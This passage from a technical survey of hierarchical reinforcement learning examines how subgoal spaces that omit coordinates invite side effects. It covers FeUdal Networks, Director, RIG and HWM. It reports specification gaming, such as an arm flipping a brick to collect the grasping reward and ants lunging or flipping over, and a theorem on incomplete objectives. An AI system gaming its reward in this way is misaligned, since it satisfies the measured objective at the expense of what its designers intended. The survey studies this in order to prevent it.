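In the mildest case, a coordinate left out of the subgoal settles wherever movement is easiest. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023), which studies how agents can exploit symmetries in a robot's body, describes an ant that had to walk towards goals in eight directions. A single policy controlled the ant, and its reward depended on progress and energy use but not on the direction the body faced. For four of the directions, a leg already pointed at the goal, and the ant walked without turning. For the other four, it first rotated until a leg pointed at the goal. If the manager only needs the ant to reach a position, its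 heading doesn't matter. A coordinate that affects neither speed nor effort is even less predictable, because nothing in training fixes its value.

The situation is worse when an extreme value of the excluded coordinate helps the worker reach the subgoal. Suppose the subgoal is 4 metres away, c is 10, and the worker's reward at each step is the negative of its remaining distance. An ant that walks 0.4 metres per step arrives on the tenth step. Its remaining distances are 3.6, 3.2 and so on down to 0, so its total reward is −18. An ant that hurls itself forward at 0.8 metres per step arrives on the fifth step with a total of −8, even if it lands on its back and stays there. Because the subgoal excludes speed and posture, the worker earns more reward by giving up control of both.

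This incentive is much weaker if the worker's reward is the reduction in distance, as the Walker's is. Both ants then collect 4 before discounting. With the Walker's discount factor of 1 − 1/72, the totals are about 3.76 for walking and 3.89 for the lunge.

*Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) reports a related problem from real training runs. Its researchers say that "rolling" often occurs when an agent maximises every dimension of its state without constraints. They end an episode when the ant's torso drops below 0.31 metres, which they believe encourages walking instead. They do not report a comparison with runs that lack this rule.

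The worst case is a change the worker cannot undo. In the earlier example of three end states, an ant on its back tied for the best reward under x and y. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), which presents a search method for tasks that are hard to explore, treats such an ant as dead because it cannot recover and the rest of the episode is useless. Its code checks whether the torso is below a height of 0.2 or upside down. An ant that flips on the same step it reaches the goal still counts as dead, whereas a worker with an x, y subgoal would receive full reward for that step.

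The designer's rules and the worker's skill both affect whether a change is permanent. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) altered the ant task so that the robot could recover from a fall, and ended an episode only after the robot had been upside down for a second. An irreversible change can also happen to an object whose position f excludes. Srivastava and Jerath note that in Ant Fall, the agent can no longer complete the task once the block is misplaced.

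### How far ahead the worker looks

An overturned ant will do badly on its next subgoal, so a worker whose return included later subgoals would have an incentive to stay upright. If the return covers only the current c steps, as Nachum and colleagues define it, flipping over on the last step does not lower it.

*Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Manenti and Iannelli, 2025) instead extends the worker's return beyond the c steps. The worker then receives a new subgoal from the manager and goes on collecting discounted reward. Suppose an overturned ant stays 1 unit away from every later subgoal. With a discount factor of 0.99, it loses up to 100 in total, far more than the 10 it gained by throwing itself forward. The loss shrinks if the manager learns to give an overturned ant subgoals close to where it lies.

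Gehring and colleagues do something similar in practice. The Walker gets a new subgoal after at most 72 steps, but the simulation normally restarts only after 100 subgoals, and the worker's value estimates carry over from one subgoal to the next. The next subgoal may use any of the 31 feature sets, so a posture that made other subgoals hard to reach would lower the worker's expected return. This helps with damage that affects the worker's own later movements, but not with a block in the wrong place unless the block gets in the worker's way.

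### The flipped brick

A robot arm that learned to turn over a toy brick is an example of an excluded coordinate. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes training a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When the agent earned reward only for a finished stack, it learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers therefore added shaping rewards for intermediate steps. In one version, the agent received 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it.

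The program treated the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which Popov and colleagues describe as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". In one of the failures they report, the agent collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over, which they explain was possible because the program measured from the wrong point on the brick. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies that point as the bottom face, which is high off the table when the brick is upside down. The post describes a reward for the height of that face, but Krakovna later corrected this in the comments, saying that the agent received a fixed reward once the face was above 3 centimetres, so lifting it higher earned nothing extra.

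This was a shaped reward for a single policy, with no manager or subgoals, but the same thing can happen with a subgoal because the worker reward has the same structure. Suppose f(s) is the height of the brick's bottom face and the subgoal is a height above 3 centimetres. The reached set then contains both a brick in the gripper and a brick upside down on the table. Both earn the same reward because f excludes the brick's orientation, and flipping the brick is easier than grasping it.

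The designers left out orientation because they expected the height to imply a grasp, as it would have if the arm had moved the way they had in mind. Choosing x and y for an ant similarly assumes that an ant that reaches the target is also standing.

The brick-stacking agent gave up a possible reward of 1 when it settled for flipping the brick. In a hierarchy, a worker that did the same would give up nothing, because only the manager earns the task reward. The manager could try other heights, but it could not specify a grasp unless f distinguished a held brick from a flipped one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification that brings back the excluded orientation by requiring the top face to be above the bottom face, and also requires the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

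### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how much harm an incomplete objective can do. In their model, a person gives a robot an objective that covers only some of the things the person cares about. The model makes four main assumptions:

- The world has L attributes, and the person's utility U is continuous and rises with every one of them.
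- The feasible states are those with C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. At the limit, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value b_i.
- The robot's objective is continuous and rises with J of the attributes, where J is less than L. It ignores the rest.
- The robot changes the world gradually and without a time limit, until its objective approaches the highest feasible value or grows without bound.

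Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective includes.

The main theorem states when this must leave the person badly off. Its condition is that, for every level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. If this condition holds, then for any level u, however low, and any omitted attribute k, the robot will eventually push utility down to u or below if b_k is low enough. If the condition fails, there is an incomplete objective that the robot can pursue fully while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

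A calculation based on the paper's example shows the pattern. A recommendation system has four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being). Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at 2, 2, 6 and 7, with a utility of 17. If its objective includes only the first two attributes and none can fall below zero, it ends at about 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0. Utility drops to 14.1, whereas 5, 5, 5 and 5 would have given 20. The loss is small because no attribute can fall below zero.

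### Does the theorem apply to a worker with c steps?

The worker's objective is incomplete whenever the task depends on an excluded coordinate. The model also assumes that every attribute trades off against every other, which is true only of some coordinates. An ant may move faster if it gives up some balance, but it may not have to give up anything to arrive with a joint at one angle rather than another.

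The assumption that more is always better fails for the worker's reward, which is highest at the subgoal. The worker can therefore gain by sacrificing its posture only during the approach, when doing so can get it there sooner. The assumption doesn't fit the excluded coordinates well either, since a task usually needs a joint angle to be within some range rather than as large as possible.

Giving the worker only a few steps per subgoal limits how much it can change the excluded coordinates, since an ant can move its body only so far in ten steps. But a new subgoal does not restore those coordinates. If f stays the same for all 50 manager decisions in an episode, the worker can neglect the same coordinates 50 times in a row, and a single irreversible change lasts for the rest of the episode. Over millions of training steps, the worker also has many chances to find ways to gain reward by changing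 the excluded coordinates, however short each attempt is.

Finally, the theorem's conclusion that utility can become arbitrarily low requires an attribute that can fall far enough. An ant's loss is bounded because the worst it can do is fail for the rest of a 500-step episode, but that may still mean failing the whole task.

The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a worker with c steps will cause harm, but a weaker form of the argument behind its first result still applies. Wherever the worker can gain reward by sacrificing an excluded coordinate, training favours doing so.

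Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a more hopeful result for the case where a person can replace the robot's objective at regular intervals. The objective must contain the J attributes that add the most utility per unit of the limited resource at that moment. The robot must also be efficient, giving up an omitted attribute only in exchange for one that its objective includes. Under these conditions and some smoothness assumptions, small changes that raise the objective also raise utility. Without the efficiency assumption, switching the robot off immediately gives the best worst-case guarantee.

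A manager also gives new instructions at regular intervals, but with a fixed f it can change only the target values, so it cannot add the torso's tilt to the subgoal when the ant begins to lean. HSD-3 comes closer to meeting this result's conditions, because its manager chooses which features the subgoal includes and can add the feet when the robot goes downstairs. Even then, the efficiency assumption is doubtful for a worker still learning, since it may fall over without gaining anything.

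*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) raises the related concern that a reward learned from human choices can treat a means as an end, since people often prefer a state for what it leads to. In the paper's main example, even slight confusion between means and ends produces severe misalignment. A subgoal deliberately makes a means the worker's end, but the manager replaces the subgoal every few steps, so the result does not carry over directly.

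### Leaving side effects to the manager

One reply to these concerns is that the manager's reward already discourages bad side effects. In *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the worker is rewarded for moving closer to the subgoal, and the manager receives the environment's reward accumulated while the worker acts. If distant subgoals often leave the ant on its back, the manager's return falls, and the manager can learn to choose nearer ones.

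This can work when different subgoals produce different side effects. But the manager's only evidence that the ant fell is a poor return, and it can respond only by choosing another point in the same space. The worker gets no signal to move differently, so if it tends to fall wherever it goes, no choice of x and y solves the problem. With sparse task rewards, the manager may also get the same zero return whether the ant fell or was just slow.

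Some evidence suggests that extra reward helps the manager more than the worker. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) gives an extra reward to the manager, the worker or both in ant tasks, including a maze with sparse rewards. Rewarding both worked best, and rewarding only the manager beat rewarding only the worker, especially when task rewards were sparse. However, the extra reward was meant to improve exploration, and the experiments compared success rates and task reward, so they do not establish that a manager can correct a worker's careless behavior.

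*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) gives each level its own reward function, based on what a person specifies. The worker's reward can depend on the state, the current subtask and the action, so it can cover how the worker carries out a subtask. A designer can therefore put a preference about posture in the worker's reward and a preference about the order of subtasks in the manager's.

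### Adding posture and velocity

A designer can also add the missing coordinates to the subgoal. This is useful in GoalWall, where the Walker could not do well without control of its feet. But the same study shows that each added feature makes subgoals harder to reach and gives the manager another number to choose. A learned map may pick up a useful coordinate without a designer's help, as Nachum and colleagues found with the block's position in Ant Block.

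*Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) extends an ant maze's goals from x and y alone to 29 numbers, including joint positions and velocities, but still counts a success whenever the ant comes within 1 metre of the target in x and y. The training goals therefore specify much more than the test requires. The change makes the environment harder, and the paper does not present it as a cure for side effects.

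Often the same limit applies to every subgoal, so the manager does not need to choose a posture. The designer can then leave the tilt out of f and enforce the limit with a fixed rule, which adds nothing to the manager's action space. For the ant that turned before walking, *Addressing imperfect symmetry* ended the episode whenever the ant's heading strayed more than 25 degrees from its initial heading. The rule removed the preference for certain headings without adding heading to the reward.

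Gehring and colleagues also use a fixed rule to discourage falling. If the Walker's torso drops below 0.9 metres or tilts by more than 1.4 radians, the worker receives −1 and the simulation restarts. In the tasks, a fall ends the episode with the same penalty. The worker was therefore penalised for falling even when subgoals used the smaller subsets, and the good results for those subsets may depend on this rule.

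Ending the episode when the worker falls can backfire if the worker's reward at every step is the negative of its remaining distance to the subgoal. A worker that stays 2 units from its subgoal loses 2 per step until the episode ends, so falling at once would improve its return if the end of an episode counts as zero future reward. The Walker has less reason to fall, because it earns positive rewards for progress and gives up future ones when the simulation restarts. With HIRO's form of reward, the designer would need to penalize falling by more than the losses it avoids.

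### Giving the worker more than the subgoal reward

The last remedy adds part of the task reward, or a penalty for side effects, to the worker's reward. Researchers disagree about whether the worker should receive any task reward. Klissarov and colleagues report that Dayan and Hinton, who proposed an early manager-and-worker scheme in the 1990s, argued that lower levels should learn only from their own reward. *MGHRL* (2019) follows this principle. Its subgoals specify only positions, and the worker's reward never depends on whether the task succeeds. FeUdal Networks give the worker both its own reward and the task reward.

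The best evidence for including task reward comes from a slightly different setting. According to Klissarov and colleagues, Sutton and colleagues found that skills that take the environment's reward into account are much more effective for planning than skills that ignore it. Zahavy and colleagues treat the balance as a constrained optimisation problem, which lets an algorithm adjust the weights during training. Klissarov and colleagues add that nobody has yet examined the trade-offs thoroughly.

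Manenti and Iannelli leave the worker's reward to the designer and suggest combining task reward with distance to the subgoal. They prove that the two levels' value estimates converge when they learn together, given bounded rewards, finite sets of states, actions and subgoals, and some conditions on how the agents learn. Adding a bounded side-effect penalty therefore need not invalidate this guarantee. The proof doesn't cover neural networks on continuous robots. It also shows convergence to an equilibrium in which each level does the best it can given the other, and a careless worker and a manager that has adapted to it could be in such an equilibrium.

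Task reward trains the worker to help with the task, but it also weakens the division of work between manager and worker. Two workers given the same subgoal in the same position may behave differently if their tasks differ, so the manager can't rely on a subgoal to mean the same thing in both. A sparse task reward also adds little within c steps. For example, an ant that falls halfway through a maze usually wouldn't have received any reward yet even if it had stayed upright.

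A direct penalty avoids both problems when the designer knows which side effect to prevent. In *Continual Learning of Control Primitives* (2020), an ant receives −300 for flipping over. Its distance-based reward is at most 1 per step, or 200 over its 200 steps, so good positioning cannot make up for a flip. The paper lists the penalty as part of the task setup and does not test the ant without it.

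For side effects that the designer cannot list, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider requiring the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. In their model, a suitably chosen objective then agrees with the person's utility in every state the robot can reach, so the robot cannot gain at the person's expense. They concede that this is difficult when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. A robot's designer knows which observed coordinates f excludes, but cannot hold them all fixed. An ant has to change its joint angles to walk, so penalizing every change would discourage walking. The designer still has to separate the coordinates that may change freely, such as the joint angles, from those that the worker should leave alone, such as the torso's tilt or the position of a block that the manager will need later.

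## Subgoals in spaces learned for another purpose: FeUdal Networks, autoencoders and Director

When an agent receives only camera images, the designer has no list of joint angles and positions to choose from, and raw pixels make a poor subgoal space. But such an agent usually contains a neural network that turns each image into a shorter list of numbers, called the latent state. FeUdal Networks and Director both set subgoals in a latent space, although neither trains that space to produce good subgoals. The space in FeUdal Networks is shaped by task reward, while the one in Director is shaped mainly by reconstructing images.

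### A direction instead of a target

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent for Atari video games and 3D mazes. Its network f turns the screen image into a latent state. From this the manager computes a vector g of length 1, which specifies a direction in the latent space but no distance. It issues a new direction at every step, and the worker acts on the sum of the most recent ones, so its instructions change smoothly. With c = 10, the worker's reward for following them is

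r_t = (1/c) × the sum over i = 1, …, c of cos(f(s_t) − f(s_{t−i}), g_{t−i})

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The formula takes each of the last ten directions, compares it with how the latent state has moved since the manager issued it, and averages the results.

End states at the same angle from the goal direction earn the same reward, however far away they are. Suppose the latent space has two dimensions and the direction is (1, 0). Movements of (0.1, 0) and (5, 0) both earn the full reward of 1, and movements of (0.3, 0.4) and (3, 4) both earn 0.6. The states that count as reaching the subgoal therefore form a cone that opens out from the starting point. HIRO's displacements also specify a length, so the states that count as reaching its subgoal form a ball around a target.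 Any two screens with the same latent state also earn the same reward.

Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can shift the latent state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many places. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, one learned direction made the worker swim up for air. The agent did significantly worse with absolute targets instead of directions.

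The worker maximises R + αR′, where R is the return from the game, R′ is the return from following directions and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Two end states that match the direction equally well can therefore still differ in value to the worker if one leads to a higher score.

### The manager's own gradient

The whole agent is one differentiable network, so the simplest training method would adjust the manager through the worker's actions. But then g would be just another internal signal, and nothing would make it mean a direction. Vezhnevets and colleagues instead train the manager with what they call a transition policy gradient:

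∇g_t = A_t ∇_θ cos(f(s_{t+c}) − f(s_t), g_t(θ))

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and A_t is the return minus the return the manager expected. The update turns g_t towards the direction in which the latent state moved over the next c steps if the return was better than expected, and away from it if the return was worse. The manager can learn from where the worker ended up without following each of its actions. The update is a true policy gradient if the worker's movements scatter around g_t in a bell-shaped pattern called the von Mises–Fisher distribution. The worker's reward encourages this pattern.

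The update treats the recorded movement of the latent state as fixed, because otherwise the network could raise the cosine by changing f without choosing a better direction. As a result, the update does not train f to make angles in the latent space meaningful. Task reward shapes the latent state through its role as an input to the manager's decision.

### Results on games and mazes

The main baseline was an LSTM, a standard network with memory, of about the same size but without a hierarchy. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with lethal traps and rare rewards, FeUdal Networks solved the first room in under 200 million training steps and later scored up to 2,600 points. The LSTM took more than 300 million steps to reach 400 points, the score for solving the first room, and stayed there until about 900 million.

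Results on the other games varied. FeUdal Networks were far ahead on *Ms. Pacman*, *Amidar*, *Gravitar* and *Enduro*, and scored seven times as much as the next best agent on *Frostbite*. There was no difference on *Hero* and *Space Invaders*, and the LSTM scored higher on *Seaquest*, *Breakout* and *Alien*. FeUdal Networks also learned faster and scored higher on four maze tasks that require memory. The training curves average the best five of 100 runs with randomly drawn settings, so they show the performance of well-tuned agents rather than typical runs.

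The method is still used as a baseline. *HERAKLES* (2025), a paper on agents that acquire skills in open-ended environments, re-implements it with the same ten-step horizon.

### Why the space is under-defined

Nachum and colleagues call a space learned in this way "under-defined", because it may not let the manager express every subtask as a subgoal. Training on task reward preserves a feature of the screen only if that feature has helped the agent to earn or predict reward. For example, if an agent has earned points only for picking up a key, its latent state may not distinguish an open door from a closed one, in which case the manager has no direction that means "open the door", and the worker earns the same direction reward whether the door is open or not. The problem is worse when rewards are rare and the agent most needs subgoals, because an agent that has found no reward learns very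 little about which features to keep.

The HIRO variant that borrowed this design failed completely on all three ant tasks, and end-to-end learning again did poorly when Nachum and colleagues compared it with other learned spaces. The Atari results are compatible with this criticism. In the Atari experiments, the worker also receives the game's reward, so it can learn a subtask that the manager cannot express. When Vezhnevets and colleagues removed that reward from the worker, performance fell, although it was still better than with absolute targets or a different manager gradient.

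When the subgoal space changes along with the policies, the shifting subgoals also severely hinder the manager's exploration. *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem.

### Learning a space by reconstructing images

An autoencoder trains without task reward, by reducing the difference between an image and the decoder's reconstruction of it from the encoder's short code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over codes instead of a single code, and a penalty keeps these distributions close to one standard Gaussian. As a result, a code drawn at random usually decodes to a plausible image, so an agent can invent subgoals by sampling codes.

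Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, used this to train robot arms. Their method, RIG, has a single policy and no manager, but the policy earns the kind of reward a worker would. RIG first collects images with a simple exploration policy, 10,000 of them for most tasks, and trains the autoencoder on them. It then draws random codes as practice goals, and for each move to a next state s′ the policy earns

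reward = −‖e(s′) − z‖

where e(s′) is the mean of the encoder's distribution for the new image and z is the goal's code. RIG continues to train the autoencoder as the policy reaches new situations. To give the trained robot a task, a person supplies an image of the desired result, and the encoder converts it into a code.

All images with the same code earn the same reward, so the reward depends only on what the autoencoder's loss leads it to encode. That loss adds up errors over pixels. Suppose a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, contains a puck that covers 16 pixels. If the decoder leaves out the puck, the squared error is at most 16. If it misses a change of 0.1 in the brightness of the whole scene, the squared error is 4,096 × 0.01, or about 41. An autoencoder with room for only one of these facts should keep the brightness, which the robot cannot change, and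 drop the puck, which it is supposed to push. The policy would then earn full reward for putting its arm in the right place, wherever the puck was, and would lose reward whenever the brightness differed from that of the goal image.

Only things that vary take up capacity in the code, because the decoder can learn a constant background. RIG's scenes contained little more than an arm, a table and one or two objects, which probably helped. On a real arm, RIG learned to push a puck from about 25,000 samples. Over 15 trials, it left the puck 4.5 centimetres from the target on average, compared with 14.9 centimetres for hindsight experience replay on raw pixels. In simulated pushing, changing only the reward from pixel error to distance between codes made learning faster. An ordinary autoencoder, without the Gaussian penalty, often gave distances that did not lead to meaningful behaviour.

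A single image does not show velocity, so even with perfect reconstruction, RIG gives the same reward for a sliding puck as for one at rest in the same place. Nair and colleagues assume for simplicity that each image contains the full state, and suggest adding memory where it does not.

### How Director sets a subgoal

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced Director, an agent that builds its subgoals from a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen next. Four parts of the agent learn at the same time.

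The world model combines its previous latent state, the last action and the new observation into a latent state of 1,024 numbers. It is trained so that a decoder can rebuild the observation from the latent state, another network can predict the task reward from it, and the latent state is easy to predict from the previous one. Because the latent state depends on earlier observations, it can include velocities. The reward term also favors keeping small details that matter to the task, which training on pixel error alone might lose.

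A second network, the goal autoencoder, compresses the 1,024 numbers into eight choices with eight options each, so there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible codes. Every 8 steps the manager picks a code, and the decoder turns it back into a vector g of 1,024 numbers. The manager learns from the task reward plus a smaller novelty bonus, which is high when the goal autoencoder reconstructs a state badly.

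The worker receives the current latent state and g, and chooses the actions. Writing f(s′) for the latent state after a move, its reward is

r = g · f(s′) / m², where m is the larger of ‖g‖ and ‖f(s′)‖

This equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, multiplied by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. Hafner and colleagues included the lengths because a plain cosine would encourage the worker to stay near the origin of the latent space, where a small movement can make its vector point in any direction.

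Director's worker gets no task reward. Its value estimate extends beyond the 8 steps that each subgoal lasts, as if the subgoal stayed the same, so the worker can learn to approach distant subgoals. This also gives the worker some reason to avoid arriving in a state it cannot stay in.

### Which latent states tie

The reward reaches its maximum of 1 only when f(s′) equals g. Quite different states can earn the same lower reward. For example, a latent state that points in the same direction as g but is half as long earns 0.5, and so does one that is as long as g but 60 degrees off. To see how this differs from Euclidean distance, let g be the two-dimensional vector (1, 0).

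| Latent end state | Director's reward | Minus Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | −0.63 |
| (0.8, 1.2) | 0.38 | −1.22 |

The state vector's second number can rise from 0 to 0.6 without affecting Director's reward, because g has a zero there. Once the state vector becomes longer than g, the reward falls. Euclidean distance penalises any rise in the second number above 0.

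Hafner and colleagues tested several rewards, and the three based on this kind of product all worked well, while Euclidean distance did substantially worse. They suggest this is because a subgoal can ignore a dimension by setting it to zero, but they did not test this explanation. The manager also cannot directly choose which dimensions to ignore, because it picks a code and the decoder fills in all 1,024 numbers. For future work, they suggest masks that would let the manager specify only the relevant parts of the state. HSD-3 already had something similar for its hand-chosen features.

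### Director's results

The main test was a harder version of the ant maze. The ant gets a first-person camera image and readings from its own body, but no coordinates or overhead view. It earns reward only while it is in the goal zone, and episodes last 3,000 steps. Director learned to reach the goal in all four mazes. DreamerV2, a single-level agent built on the same kind of world model, succeeded only in the smallest. Plan2Explore, which adds a novelty bonus to a single-level agent, made some progress in the smallest maze but often flipped the ant over. An overturned ant sees the maze upside down, so flipping changes its latent state and probably reduces the reward Director's worker receives, whereas a reward based only on x, y position would be the same whether or not the ant was upright.

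In a second set of tasks, the agent had to step on coloured pads in the correct order and received a reward only at the end. Director solved the versions with three to six pads, while Plan2Explore struggled with five and failed with six.

Director also learned many of the 55 Atari games and 20 visual control tasks that Hafner and colleagues tried, even when its worker received no task reward. When they gave the worker task reward at half the weight of the subgoal reward, Director caught up with DreamerV2. They see training the worker without task reward as an advance on FeUdal Networks, where the worker's access to task reward makes it unclear what the manager contributes. They also write that FeUdal Networks showed no clear benefit over an LSTM. That seems too harsh given the results on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Frostbite*.

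In another ablation, the manager chose the 1,024 numbers directly, and the agent did surprisingly well in some environments but failed where rewards were sparser. In a further ablation, in the ant maze, the manager needed the novelty bonus, but the bonus harmed the worker by making its leg movements too chaotic.

### What decoded subgoals show

The world model can turn any subgoal into an image. In one ant maze, these images show the manager aiming first for a purple wall, then for the reward object and finally for the brown wall behind it. In *Crafter*, a survival game, they show an inventory with more wood and stone. In *Pong* they show a higher score, so the manager passes the whole task to the worker, even though the worker receives no task reward.

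Hafner and colleagues hope people could use such images to audit failures or intervene. The images show roughly where the manager is sending the worker, but the reward depends on the subgoal's 1,024 numbers, and an image leaves out some of their information. For a walking robot, the decoded subgoal is a body leaning forward with both feet off the ground. Hafner and colleagues think the vector probably also specifies high forward speed, which a still image cannot show. Two subgoals could therefore decode to the same image but reward different speeds.

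An image also doesn't show how much each part of it matters. In a maze where the agent collected balloons, the decoded subgoals included wall textures, but the worker reached the balloons whatever the walls looked like. Someone could not tell from the subgoal alone that the balloon mattered and the texture did not. They would need to compare many end states that earn the same reward and see what varies among them. A convincing image also doesn't prove that the subgoal is possible, because the decoder will produce an image for any vector.

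### Making Director's subgoals reachable

Director's goal autoencoder learns from all states in the replay buffer, regardless of the agent's current state. Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2025), in *Multi-Resolution Skills for HRL Agents*, argue that this is why Director falls behind single-level agents on tasks that need agility. They replace the autoencoder with several decoders that also take the current state as input. Each learns from pairs of states a fixed time apart (8, 16, 32 or 64 steps), so it produces states that the agent has been reaching in about that time. They also keep one unrestricted decoder. The manager chooses a decoder and a code, and the decoded state becomes the worker's goal, as in Director.

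The table shows total reward per episode, with the standard deviation over four runs. DreamerV3 is a newer single-level agent.

| Task | Director | Multi-Resolution Skills | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 435 ± 129 | 866 ± 29 | 922 ± 6 |
| Quadruped run | 719 ± 20 | 925 ± 19 | 937 ± 15 |
| Hopper hop | 380 ± 55 | 511 ± 56 | 487 ± 85 |
| Large ant maze | 1,982 ± 280 | 2,224 ± 395 | 0 ± 0 |

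DreamerV3 trained four times as often, which makes the remaining gaps hard to interpret. The comparison with Director is more informative because the worker's reward is the same in both methods. Latent states that receive equal reward for a given subgoal in one method also do so in the other, and the gain comes from which subgoals the manager can set.

Reachability alone does not seem to explain that gain, which required a choice between near and distant subgoals. With a single decoder for 64, 32 or 16 steps, the agent scored 511, 329 and 484 on cheetah run, which is not a consistent improvement on Director's 435.

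The manager in *DHP* (2025) plans a tree of latent subgoals between the current state and the goal, tests which ones the worker can reach, and gives the worker the first reachable one.

### Planning without a worker policy

The newest systems keep latent subgoals but drop the worker's policy and reward. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) presents HWM, which has two world models in one latent space. One predicts the effect of single actions, and the other predicts the effect of longer stretches of action, each summarised in a short code. Given a goal image, a search procedure looks for a sequence of these codes that ends near the goal's latent state. The first state along that path becomes the subgoal. A second search then finds actions that minimise

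‖z − F(a)‖₁

where z is the subgoal, F(a) is the latent state that the short-range model predicts for actions a, and the bars denote the sum of absolute differences. This cost takes the place of the worker reward. Two action sequences tie if their predicted end states are equally far from z, even if the real outcomes would differ.

Every latent dimension contributes to this cost, as in the Euclidean distance that worked badly in Director. Including every dimension may do less harm here because z is a prediction of where the robot could soon be, so the robot can more often match it closely in every dimension.

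On a real robot arm, HWM picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 70 per cent of trials, and a box in 60 per cent. The same short-range model without the upper level never succeeded with either. Picking up an object requires first moving away from the final arrangement, so a planner that only compares its prediction with the goal image gets stuck. In simulated pushing with the goal 75 steps away, the upper level raised success from 17 to 61 per cent. Many of the arm's remaining failures were near misses or errors in judging depth, which suggests that the subgoals lost detail the lower level needed. HWM can decode its subgoals into images, but uses the images only for display.

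The paper suggests that longer tasks may need a coarser space for the upper level. *Orbis 2* (2026), a hierarchical world model for driving, likewise notes that related work uses one latent space for both levels. Its own abstract level has a separate predictor.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that planning inside a learned model searches for the model's errors, so a plan that is optimal in imagination can be impossible in reality. Director shares this risk because both its policies train on imagined experience. The paper recommends treating imagined plans as proposals and checking them against experience, for example by testing whether they are feasible and correcting them during execution. It also says that a useful world model learns which latent states the agent can reach, a property that neither task reward nor reconstruction directly trains.

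Subgoals can be improved without changing the space they are specified in. Xiang and Liu (2026), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, replaced HWM's upper search with a small network that proposes the code directly, and left the upper world model unchanged. Success rates rose by 19 to 36 percentage points on three of four simulated benchmarks and stayed level on the fourth. So, at least in simulation, part of HWM's shortfall came from how it searched for subgoals and not from the latent space.

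## A representation with a suboptimality bound: Nachum and colleagues, 2018

In their work on near-optimal representations, Nachum and colleagues define the return an agent loses because its manager can act only through the subgoal space. They prove an upper bound on this loss and derive from it a way to train the representation map f. The training signals that shape the subgoal spaces of FeUdal Networks and Director do not measure this loss.

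### A subgoal as a label for a behaviour

Suppose the worker is fully trained. In state s with subgoal g, it then follows some particular policy for the next c steps, and Ψ(s, g) denotes that policy. With the ordinary worker reward,

Ψ(s_t, g) = the policy π that maximises the sum over k = 1, …, c of γ^(k−1) × E[−D(f(s_{t+k}), g)]

where E is the expected value when the worker follows π. The policy's actions may depend on the current state and on how many of the c steps have passed.

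For the manager, g is now a label for a behaviour. The worker need not arrive at g, as long as choosing g produces useful movement. Changing f changes which behaviour each subgoal produces, and a poor f leaves some behaviours with no subgoal at all. The suboptimality of the representation is

SubOpt(Ψ) = the largest value, over all states s, of V*(s) − V_hier(s)

V_hier is the value the agent achieves with the best possible choice of subgoals. V* is the value it would achieve if the manager could pick any c-step policy directly. Both assume the best possible manager, so SubOpt depends on what the subgoal space allows, not on how well training goes.

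### Recovering the effect of every behaviour

The simplest case is c = 1, where a behaviour is a single action. The function φ(s, a) maps each state s and action a to a subgoal. The theorem uses total variation distance to compare the distribution of next states under action a with the distribution the worker produces when given that subgoal. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

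**Theorem 1.** If some φ keeps this distance at or below ε for every state and action, then SubOpt(Ψ) ≤ Cε, where C = 2γR_max/(1 − γ)².

R_max is the largest absolute task reward, and the task reward may depend only on the state. ε now stands for an error in probabilities, not the tolerance for reaching a subgoal.

The worker only has to reproduce an action's effect, so one subgoal can serve for two actions with the same effect. Suppose a robot on a grid can move left, right, up or down, and f keeps only its x-coordinate. Subgoals to the left and right work as intended. Moving up and moving down both leave x unchanged, so they earn the same reward, and a worker that always breaks the tie by going up will never go down. No subgoal then produces the effect of moving down, so ε is 1 and the theorem gives no useful limit. SubOpt may still be zero if the task never requires moving down, so the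 theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The constant C reflects how errors accumulate. At each step, the worker has up to an ε chance of ending in the wrong state. After that, its reward can fall short by up to 2R_max per step, or 2R_max/(1 − γ) in total. Because this can happen at every step, C includes another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

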